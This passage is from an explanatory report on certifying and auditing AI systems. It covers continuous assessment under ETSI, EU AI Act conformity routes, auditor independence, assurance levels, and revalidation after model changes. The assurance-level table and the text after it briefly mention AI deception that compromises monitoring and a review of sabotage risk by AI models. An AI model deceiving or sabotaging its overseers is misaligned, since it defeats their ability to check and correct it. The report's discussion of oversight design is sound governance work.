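| Certification | An accredited certification body | A certificate or mark, which the body can revoke |

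On every path, ACME's software runs the measurements and produces the assessment report. In a self-assessment, ACME reviews that report and records the result. ETSI requires whoever judges the evidence to stay independent and objective, which is difficult when a company judges its own product. The most ACME can do is separate the reviewers from the engineers who built the assistant. Each system must also have a named owner with the authority to accept its risks, so there is a record of who accepted a 0.5% leak rate.

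In a third-party assessment, ACME gives an outside body access to the report and the evidence, possibly through an interface that lets the body's software update the status automatically. ETSI standardises how the evidence reaches the assessor but leaves the verdict to the assessor's own procedures, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same report.

Certification builds on either of the other paths. If ACME has only assessed itself, the certification body is the first outsider to look at the evidence, so it should rescore a sample of the saved replies instead of relying on ACME's summary. Self-assessment may be enough for a shop whose assistant answers questions about parcels, but a hospital has good reason to ask for an outside check as well.

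### Who is liable for a living certificate

With a living certificate, the certification body's systems monitor the evidence and can update, renew or revoke the certificate as results arrive. ETSI makes the provider liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity, and the certification body liable for running the assessment impartially and applying the scheme's decision rules correctly.

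ACME is at fault if it deletes a failed run, and the certification body is at fault if its software reads a fail as a pass. But ACME's scanner looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers, so it could record no problems in a week when replies revealed patients' diagnoses. ACME would have supplied accurate evidence and the body would have applied the rules correctly, but the metric would have missed the harm. A scheme can cover such cases by making whoever approves a metric responsible for it.

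A technical specification can't create legal liability. That depends on contracts and national law, and the hospital usually has no contract with ACME's certification body. Patients had the same problem when the French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the implants. It did have to act on evidence that they might not comply, and national law would determine when patients could claim against it. A certification body that receives evidence continuously would get far more of these warnings, so it would find it harder to argue that it had none.

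### Which decisions software can make

Automatic revocation would cause good systems to lose their certificates by chance. Under the decision rule worked out earlier, ACME passes if it finds at most four leaks in 2,000 outputs. An assistant with a true leak rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the threshold, would still exceed four leaks in about 5% of weekly samples. If one such week were enough to revoke the certificate, the assistant would have about a 94% chance of losing it within a year.

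Requiring two failed weeks in a row reduces that chance to about 12%. An assistant that leaks in 1% of its outputs would fail almost every week, so the stricter condition would delay its revocation by only a week. During that week, the public register could show the certificate as under review.

A reasonable division of work would let software make the decisions that are easy to reverse:

| Decision | Who makes it |
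|---|---|
| Mark the status "unknown" when evidence stops arriving | Software |
| Extend the status for a week when every check passes | Software, while people review a random sample |
| Suspend the certificate after repeated failures | Software provisionally, then a person within a fixed time |
| Accept the scope, metrics and thresholds | A person |
| Resolve an inconclusive result or a dispute about its cause | A person |
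| Issue or withdraw the certificate | A person who took no part in the assessment |

The last row follows existing practice. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, at least one person who did not carry out the evaluation must make the certification decision. The EU AI Act also limits automatic withdrawal of the certificates it covers. The certifier must act proportionately, explain its decision and normally give the provider a deadline to correct the fault. The provider must also be able to appeal.

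ACME might have good grounds for an appeal if the scanner mistook order numbers for phone numbers, or if the test ran on the wrong version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, while protecting the conclusions from undue influence. The register should keep showing the suspension during an appeal, or a provider could appeal just to keep selling under a failed certificate. The hospital also needs a way to complain, because ACME won't appeal against a pass it didn't deserve.

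### Who checks the certifiers

A certificate is the last link in a chain. An accreditation body examines the certification body, which then examines ACME or its assistant. Different standards govern different kinds of assessor:

| Standard | Whom it governs | What they could do for ACME |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure the assistant's leak rate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Certify the assistant |
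| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Certify how ACME runs its organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems, in addition to 17021-1 | Certify ACME to ISO/IEC 42001 |

Accreditation applies to a stated scope. DEKRA's American accreditation, described earlier, is for certifying AI management systems, so it wouldn't support a certificate that an assistant leaks personal data in fewer than 0.5% of replies. The hospital should therefore look up what an "accredited" body is accredited for. Accreditation bodies normally publish this information.

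Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and evaluate one another under international agreements. In the EU, each member state has a single national accreditation body, so a certifier can't choose a more lenient one in its own country. Accreditors look at a certifier's procedures, staff and a sample of its work, but they don't repeat its tests. If the whole field uses a scanner that misses diagnoses, the certificate will still be wrong even when the certifier, its accreditor and the accreditor's peers have all followed their procedures.

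SOC 2 reports come from a separate system. In the United States, state boards license the accounting firms that sign them, and other accountants review those firms' work. A SOC 2 report isn't a certification, as the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) explained to its members in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a Journal of Accountancy podcast.

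### The EU AI Act's two routes

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the internal control route, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process. Under the other route, a notified body (an assessor designated by a member state) examines the quality management system and technical documentation.

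| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider chooses either route |
| Biometric systems, if those standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | Notified body |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control | Internal control |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the law for that product, often with a notified body |
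| Systems that are not high-risk | No conformity assessment under the Act |

An assistant that drafts replies about parcels would normally fall in the last row. If the hospital used it to rank emergency patients by urgency, it would become high-risk, and ACME could assess it internally. But such software may also be a medical device, and if medical device rules require a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements.

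Notified bodies can ask for the training and test data, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. They can demand access to the model only as a last resort. Once the assessment succeeds, the provider, not the notified body, signs the EU declaration of conformity. ETSI designed CABCA to keep the documentation behind that declaration up to date.

The law leaves providers to assess themselves in most of the listed high-risk uses, so a hospital that wants an independent assessment will often have to ask for voluntary certification. A notified body's certificate can last four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, although a substantial modification requires a new assessment before then.

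### What makes an assessor independent

An outside assessor can still depend on the company it assesses. In September 2026, large AI companies agreed to a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

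Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from rules that favoured accredited assessors. Her diagnosis doesn't depend on that interest, but her remedies need more scrutiny. Disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside quality review would help buyers whoever did the assessment. Accreditation would also exclude some of Schellman's competitors, perhaps including small technical groups that are good at finding faults in models. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system, and that high costs could exclude smaller developers.

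Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI* that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. This makes poor assessments easier to sell. A buyer told that an outside firm "evaluated" the assistant needs to know how the firm and ACME divided the work.

The most obvious pressure on an assessor is financial. ACME normally pays its assessor and can hire another next year if it dislikes the verdict. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the AI companies they evaluate. A laboratory with three clients can hardly afford to lose one by failing it. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a cooling-off period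 for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

Control over an audit's scope can matter as much as money. A developer may submit its best-behaved product and leave out an internal version with fewer safeguards. The audit would then be accurate about the product but misleading about the company, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. They want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria, whereas ETSI gives that job to the provider. ACME could still propose the metrics, as long as the assessor can add tests and refuse a scope that leaves out an obvious danger, such as one involving patients' diagnoses.

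An assessor who helped build the controls is assessing its own work. To prevent this, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars anyone who has advised a company on its management system from taking part in that company's certification for two years. A similar rule for CABCA would have to cover consultants who wrote the operationalization, since a flawed metric would be their mistake.

ACME also runs the tests on its own infrastructure. ETSI counts reliance on objective measurements among the safeguards for independence, but a measurement's objectivity depends on who chooses and runs it. Some schemes, such as AIUC-1, separate the testing from the audit. A cheaper safeguard is for the assessor to send its own secret tickets through an ordinary customer account and compare the leak rate with ACME's.

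Finally, the assessor needs enough access. With black-box access, it can send tickets and read replies but can't see the logs, which are within ACME's scope. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers everything, including the model's weights. Deeper access helps assessors find dangers they would otherwise miss and dismiss ones that aren't real, but each extra person who sees the system could leak its secrets. If ACME rents the model, only the supplier can offer white-box access to it.

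### How much assurance an assessment gives

Two assessors can both report finding no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Duration and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
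| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
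| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

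They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, so they have a professional interest in demand for audits.

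Few companies like ACME could spend $300,000 on a ticket assistant, but ACME's certificate could still state a level of assurance. This would prevent the common misunderstanding that continuous assessment makes evidence harder to fake. Weekly tests make the evidence more recent, but if ACME controls the scanner, the sample and the logs, it can mislead the assessor every week. At AAL-3, the auditor has continuous monitoring and the authority to look wherever it likes, and someone other than the audited company has to pay.

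### How automated platforms produce look-alike reports

A market for continuous AI certificates may face the same problems that the market for SOC 2 reports already has. Many companies need a SOC 2 report to win contracts, and dozens of vendors now sell software that collects the evidence. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) acknowledges the software's benefits. An auditor can connect to a client's systems and gather the evidence in one dashboard, whereas clients used to send dozens of screenshots.

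Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the report. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with operations overseas, and send them clients. Their advertisements promise compliance in weeks or even hours. A few accountants may then sign large numbers of reports. One member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group described reports that differed only in the client's logo.

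The auditor in such a network has two clients in practice, the company it audits and the vendor that sent the company. An auditor who gets most of its work from one vendor, and asks for two more weeks to look into a doubtful control, risks losing far more than one fee. In the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (April 2026), the AICPA sets out contract terms that can create this dependence:

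- The vendor supplies most of the auditor's clients, or the two work exclusively together.
- The vendor sells the audit as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
- The vendor fixes the deadline, whatever the auditor thinks the work requires.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to the evidence.
- A ban on disparaging the vendor effectively stops the auditor from telling the client about a problem.

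If safeguards can't reduce a serious threat to independence, the auditor should decline the work or end the arrangement. Revised AICPA guidance on independence in these engagements was due to take effect on 15 June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

In May 2026, the AICPA also issued an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The alert warned that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't tailor its work to each client, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning they don't meet professional standards.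 From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact review teams early to help them apply the guidance.

The AICPA represents accountants, and the auditors quoted in its journal, one of whom works for Schellman, compete with the cheap networks. They therefore have an interest in persuading buyers that good audits cost more. But identical sample sizes for clients with different risks are a bad sign regardless of who points them out.

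### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, became the most prominent case in 2026. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes posts in which a former client, under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused Delve of faking compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. According to the website Development Corporate, the posts also alleged that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical boilerplate and that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before clients had supplied any information.

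In a video on 3 April, the founders denied the allegations and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve had also described itself as an automation platform that gives auditors templates. Development Corporate reports that one of the audit firms named in the posts publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

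The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar said the two had "parted ways". The investor Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve and then restored a main blog entry, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Neither company's actions show whether the allegations are true. Some of Delve's clients handle American health data, so false reports could have led them to believe wrongly that they complied with federal privacy law.

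Shared text is weak evidence by itself, because auditors use standard wording for their opinions. It would be even weaker under CABCA, where shared tools and formats are meant to make reports look alike. An overseer would need to compare the parts that should differ, such as the risks, the exclusions, the raw replies and the failures. Suppose a certifier has 50 clients, each with a 10% chance of at least one failed check during the year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 have a clean year is about 0.5%, so a certifier whose clients had no failures would deserve a closer look.

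### Signs of an empty report

The hospital will usually see only ACME's report, because SOC 2 reports go to a restricted readership. It therefore can't easily compare five reports from the same auditor, as a peer reviewer can, but it can still check for several warning signs.

| Sign | What the hospital can ask |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of controls are so generic that they would fit any company | Which tools, data and staff does the description refer to? |
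| The risks have nothing to do with the use, such as no mention of health data | Who assessed the risks, and for which customers? |
| The auditor mostly asked questions and took ACME's word for the answers | Which records did the auditor inspect, and how many? |
| The report gives no version, sample size or exclusions | Which assistant did the assessor test? |
| The seller promised a clean result or a fixed completion date | Could the auditor have extended the work or reported a failure? |
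| The seller calls the auditor "AICPA-approved" | Who licenses the auditor, and what did its last peer review find? |
| The audit came in a package with compliance software | Who set the fee, and who chose the auditor? |

*Understanding SOC Automation* (2026), from the accounting firm AAFCPAs, also warns about template-like descriptions that may not reflect how the organisation works. None of these signs proves that a report is worthless. A small company with simple software may have a short report and a quick audit because there was little to examine. A well-written report is not necessarily sound either, because language models can now tailor a template to each client in seconds. The questions in the right-hand column are harder to answer convincingly if nobody did the audit work.

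### Why weak certifiers attract weak applicants

A certifier that hardly checks its applicants may end up with certificate holders who are worse than average, because an easy certificate does little for a company with a good reputation but a lot for a dubious one. Economists call this adverse selection.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by Benjamin Edelman, examined the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman checked sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, against automated tests for spyware and unwanted email. The tests rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among other sites. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about whom it admitted, didn't show this pattern.

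TRUSTe promised to check privacy practices, which aren't quite the same thing as spyware and spam. Sites that apply for seals may also do different things from other sites, but the gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. A later case also suggests that TRUSTe's checks were lax. In 2014 it settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised. A continuous AI scheme could fail in the same way if it advertised weekly checks and nobody confirmed that they had run.

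A certifier can avoid this only if dishonest applicants expect to fail. ACME's competitors with leaky assistants will apply anyway if they can choose the metric, retest until they pass, and keep their failures private.

### Random checks, assigned auditors and liability

The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

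These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI agent's judgement. But the arrangement would suit ACME's leak test well, because a second laboratory can rescore the saved replies at little cost.

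Random re-audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough to make up for the low chance of being caught. If an auditor saves $5,000 by skipping the tests and a re-audit always detects it, a 2% chance of a re-audit deters the auditor only if the penalty exceeds $250,000. With a 10% chance, the penalty only has to exceed $50,000. A scheme that can't impose large fines therefore has to re-audit often, and automated rescoring makes this affordable. Re-audit visits should also be unannounced where possible. EU law on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years.

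Peer review costs less but detects fewer problems. If a firm copies 80% of its reports from one template, a random sample of five will contain at least two copies 99% of the time. If it copies only 20%, that happens about a quarter of the time. The reviewers also belong to the same profession as the firms they review, which is why the AICPA has experts re-examine some of their conclusions. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center" as a badge for good firms. That badge would be open to adverse selection too if it were easy to get.

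Liability applies even to cases that no reviewer selects. An accountant can be liable for false claims that a vendor makes on its behalf, so it has a reason to read the vendor's advertisements. A bad audit also harms the audited company. KPMG points out that when an auditor breaches the independence rules, the client's report loses credibility. This gives honest providers a reason to choose a careful assessor, but it does little to deter a provider that needs the certificate only until it has signed the contract. To guard against this, the hospital could make ACME's contract depend on the certificate remaining valid, and require ACME to pay for a new assessment by an assessor of the hospital's choice if the certificate becomes invalid.

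## Keeping the certificate valid when the system changes

If the hospital's contract depends on a valid certificate, the certificate has to lapse when the evidence behind it no longer holds. So somebody has to notice each relevant change to the assistant, decide which of the January results it affects, and retest those parts.

### What starts a new assessment

A trigger is a date, system change or event that starts a new assessment. ETSI sorts triggers into proactive ones, such as scheduled reviews and planned updates, and reactive ones, such as data drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. Deploying a new model always starts an assessment.

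| Trigger | Example for the ticket assistant | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The weekly leak scan | Software |
| Provider's change | New instructions or a new output filter | ACME's engineers |
| Customer's change | The hospital connects its appointment system | The hospital |
| Drift | Tickets about prescriptions replace tickets about parcels | Monitoring software |
| Incident | A patient receives another patient's details | The patient |
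| Outside discovery | A researcher publishes a new attack | Security staff |

ACME can easily miss changes its customers make. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds nothing in the EU AI Act that directly requires third parties to tell the original provider when they modify a system. ACME would have to require this in its contracts or have its software report when a customer connects something new.

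### Deciding what a change affects

ACME should record each change before releasing it, with the old and new versions, the date, the person who approved it and the expected effect. It then judges whether the change is material, meaning that earlier evidence may no longer support the certificate. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because adding "quote the customer's message in full" to the instructions may multiply the leak rate, while a screen redesign can touch hundreds of files without affecting any replies. If ACME can't tell whether a change is material, it should treat it as material.

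ACME then reruns the affected tests. The certificate either continues, or the certification body restricts, suspends or withdraws it. A restriction limits the certificate to the uses or versions that the evidence still supports. A suspension pauses it until the provider fixes the problem, and a withdrawal ends the certificate.

| Change or event | What to test | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected opening hours in a help-centre article | Nothing beyond the weekly scan | Continues |
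| Reworded instructions | Leaks and quality, before release | Continues if the tests pass |
| New language model | All of the assistant's behaviour, before release | Continues for the old model until the new one passes |
| New power to pay refunds | Permissions and payments, under a new scope | Restricted to drafting replies |
| Output filter fails and replies leak data | Leaks, after the repair | Suspended |
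| Provider hid failed tests | Everything, if it applies again | Withdrawn |

Testing before release is the least disruptive of these options, because customers keep using a version that has already passed. This option isn't available if the supplier switches off the old model before ACME finishes testing the new one.

A restriction also has to block the danger itself. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, and points out that a cap on volume only limits the scale of a failure. If the new model sometimes reveals one patient's details to another, using it for 5% of tickets still exposes some patients. *R-BED* requires a restricted system with an unresolved serious danger to have a control outside the model that has been shown to stop that danger from reaching people. For this leak, ACME could remove the assistant's access to other patients'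 tickets and test that the block works.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, and Srivastava's method tries to avoid it. Each piece of evidence carries a "configuration pin", which records the settings that produced it, much like the fingerprints attached to RepoAudit's results. It also has a review date, an optional expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed component:

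| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Nothing | Nothing |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Nothing |
| Major | Evidence becomes invalid | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a set deadline, but it can't support new powers for the system. Once evidence is invalid, the claim that rested on it becomes unresolved. If a record is missing its list of dependencies, any change larger than a patch sends the record for retesting, so old results don't stay valid just because the paperwork is incomplete.

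Srivastava uses the example of a fictional customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In one test, a server-side check blocked all 60 attempts to issue a refund above the limit. A major change of model invalidates that result. The test showing that the agent can't read other customers' accounts needs to be repeated, and a drill of the monitoring system needs only a review. A second drill, which measured how quickly the monitors detect a problem, stays valid because it doesn't depend on the model. After a patch to the system prompt, all four pieces of evidence stay valid.

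That last result is the weakest part of the design, since a six-word edit to a prompt would probably count as a patch. A quick leak test on every prompt change would be safer than relying on a label chosen by ACME's own engineers. Srivastava calls the table an illustrative default and says nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions or whether it is practical for teams to keep the records. The refund agent example shows only that someone can apply the rules from start to finish.

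### Small changes that add up

Srivastava's register also doesn't model how the effects of many patches add up. Suppose a scheme treats an update as immaterial if it raises the leak rate by no more than 0.05 percentage points over the previous version. The assistant starts at 0.10%, and each of ten updates adds 0.04 points. Every update passes, and the assistant ends the year at 0.50%, five times its original rate.

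A fixed baseline prevents this. The scheme compares each version with the one the assessors examined in January, and requires a review once the rate is more than 0.10 percentage points above January's. The third update would take the rate to 0.22% and trigger a review.

A fixed baseline also makes the deterioration much easier to measure. ACME would need about 93,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.14%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need only about 2,300 from each to detect the whole rise from 0.10% to 0.50%. A provider that tests only against the previous version could therefore miss every step, even with a reasonably large sample.

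ACME already has an absolute limit of 0.5% on leaks, which would eventually stop this decline. The baseline matters more for properties without an agreed limit, such as how often the assistant misstates the refund policy. To keep using the baseline, ACME has to keep the January tickets and replies, because the supplier may retire the January model. It should also test each version on recent tickets, since the January ones will gradually stop resembling real traffic. Only a full assessment should reset the baseline, because otherwise ACME could reset it after every small decline.

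Some changes won't affect any metric the scheme tracks. A scheme can guard against those by requiring a full review after a set number of updates or a set time, whichever comes first. CERRE similarly suggests that the AI Act require periodic checks on whether minor updates have together become a major one, but warns that this would add to providers' compliance costs.

### What the EU AI Act counts as a substantial modification

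The AI Act has its own test of materiality for high-risk systems, called "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system reaches the market that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Such a change makes the system legally new, and it needs a new conformity assessment. This applies even if the current user continues to use the system, according to the text of Article 43 on the legal site SpringLex.

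When a modified product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, cited by CERRE. Under the Act's Annex VII, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a notified body that issued the original certificate must assess any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

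CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff start using it to choose employees for promotion, give it attendance and performance data, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this a likely substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate it, and the retailer would then take on the legal duties of a provider. Four milder versions of the story are harder to classify:

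| Change | Why it might be substantial |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies | It affects a wider group of people |
| It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings page | The risks change although the code and training data don't |
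| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Predictions may become much more or less accurate |

The last case is the ticket assistant's March update in a high-risk setting. The legal answer depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment, so vendors have a reason to describe expected changes as broadly as possible.

The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on medical software already does. It also points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, the test is whether an update opens new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that providers aren't discouraged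 from improving their systems. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series of papers, would benefit from that reading. Excluding routine updates is still reasonable if there is also a way to catch their cumulative effect.

A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. CERRE gives the new dates as late 2027 or 2028. A parcel-support assistant isn't high-risk, so these rules wouldn't bind ACME in the EU, but a voluntary scheme could borrow the definition.

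### Changes approved in advance

According to *Recital 128* of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning while in use aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Writing "the model may improve over time" in the documentation wouldn't meet that condition.

American law has a more detailed counterpart for medical devices. Since December 2022, it has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. FDA guidance on devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. An equivalent for the ticket assistant might look like this:

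| Part of the plan | What it contains | Illustrative entry for ACME |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Moving to later versions of the same supplier's model |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what counts as a pass | At most four leaks in 2,000 planted tickets; no fall in quality from January; return to the old model if the next weekly scan fails |
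| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | A newer model may write fuller replies and so quote more personal data |

The device must stay within its intended use, so ACME couldn't use such a plan to turn a drafting assistant into one that pays refunds. The American law also protects against gradual change. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version modified under the plan.

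The United States and the EU differ mainly in who approves the plan. In the United States, the regulator must approve it before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act's internal control route, the company that wants to make the changes also decides whether it has described them well enough. A voluntary certification scheme could follow the American model and have the assessor approve the plan.

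Even an approved plan will let some bad versions through. A model that leaks exactly 0.5% of the time has about a 3% chance of producing four or fewer leaks in 2,000 replies. If ACME tests twelve such models in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%, so the weekly scans after release are still needed.

A planned change can also cause trouble in another company's product. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and an early-warning system on the ward uses those ratings to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a change plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed the early-warning system. A good plan would require the vendor to tell the users of its output before the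 change, so that they can test their own systems.

### How long a change can go untested

A simple model shows how much the schedule matters. Suppose material changes arrive at random, once a month on average, and each check examines the version then running. The share of time during which the running version differs from the assessed one is

1 − (1 − e^(−n)) ÷ n

where n is the average number of material changes between checks. With yearly checks, n is 12 and the share is about 92%.

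The table's right-hand column assumes that ACME also notices 80% of the changes and tests the whole assistant immediately after each of those. The running version is then untested only if ACME missed the most recent change, so every figure falls to a fifth.

| Scheduled checks | Untested, with scheduled checks only | Untested, if ACME also tests after the changes it notices |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 92% | 18% |
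| Quarterly | 68% | 14% |
| Monthly | 37% | 7% |
| Weekly | 11% | 2% |

A provider that tests after each change it notices, and otherwise checks once a year, leaves its system untested for less time than one that only checks every month. But the remaining untested time comes entirely from changes nobody noticed, such as a supplier's silent update, and only scheduled checks can find those.

An untested version may be fine, but a bad one can do harm until the next check. Suppose the March model raises the leak rate from 0.2% to 1% at a support desk that sends 10,000 replies a week, which adds 80 leaks a week. If a change arrives at a random time, the next check is half an interval between checks away on average. That means about 2,080 extra leaks with yearly checks, 520 with quarterly checks and 40 with weekly ones, provided the check detects the problem.

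Software can run a leak scan every week at little cost, but auditors can't interview the hospital's staff that often. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, and review major events such as new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a model's public interface, and watch for unplanned changes to the model's settings.

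Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, though they present the scheme as a long-term vision. For example, ACME's leak result might hold only while output filter 3 is running. Software could then downgrade the result as soon as the filter stopped. Software would be much less help in checking that staff read every draft before sending it, because they can stop reading without leaving any trace in the logs.

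Srivastava instead bases the frequency on the possible consequences, using four tiers. The highest tier covers dangers that could do serious harm and have weak controls, outdated evidence or slow detection.

| Tier | Check of automatic signals | Human review | Retest of controls | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
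| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

These intervals are illustrative too. Srivastava hypothesizes that such tiers prevent more harm than other ways of dividing the effort, but lists this as untested. The two approaches can give different intervals. A hospital's emergency procedures may change only once in five years, so a schedule based on the speed of change would call for few tests of them, even though a failure could kill someone. A scheme could calculate both intervals and use the shorter.

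### When the data drifts

In ETSI's second worked example, a system goes out of date without anyone changing it. A fictional company, ACME Retail Analytics, forecasts next week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. If customers' habits change, the forecasts get worse, and the shop buys too much of some products and runs out of others.

Every day, the company uses the population stability index to compare recent data with the model's training data. To calculate the index, an analyst sorts the values of one input, such as the price of each item sold, into bins. For each bin, the analyst subtracts the training share of values from the current share, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the current share divided by the training share. The index is the sum over all the bins, and it is zero if the shares haven't changed.

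| Bin | Share in training | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Dearest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
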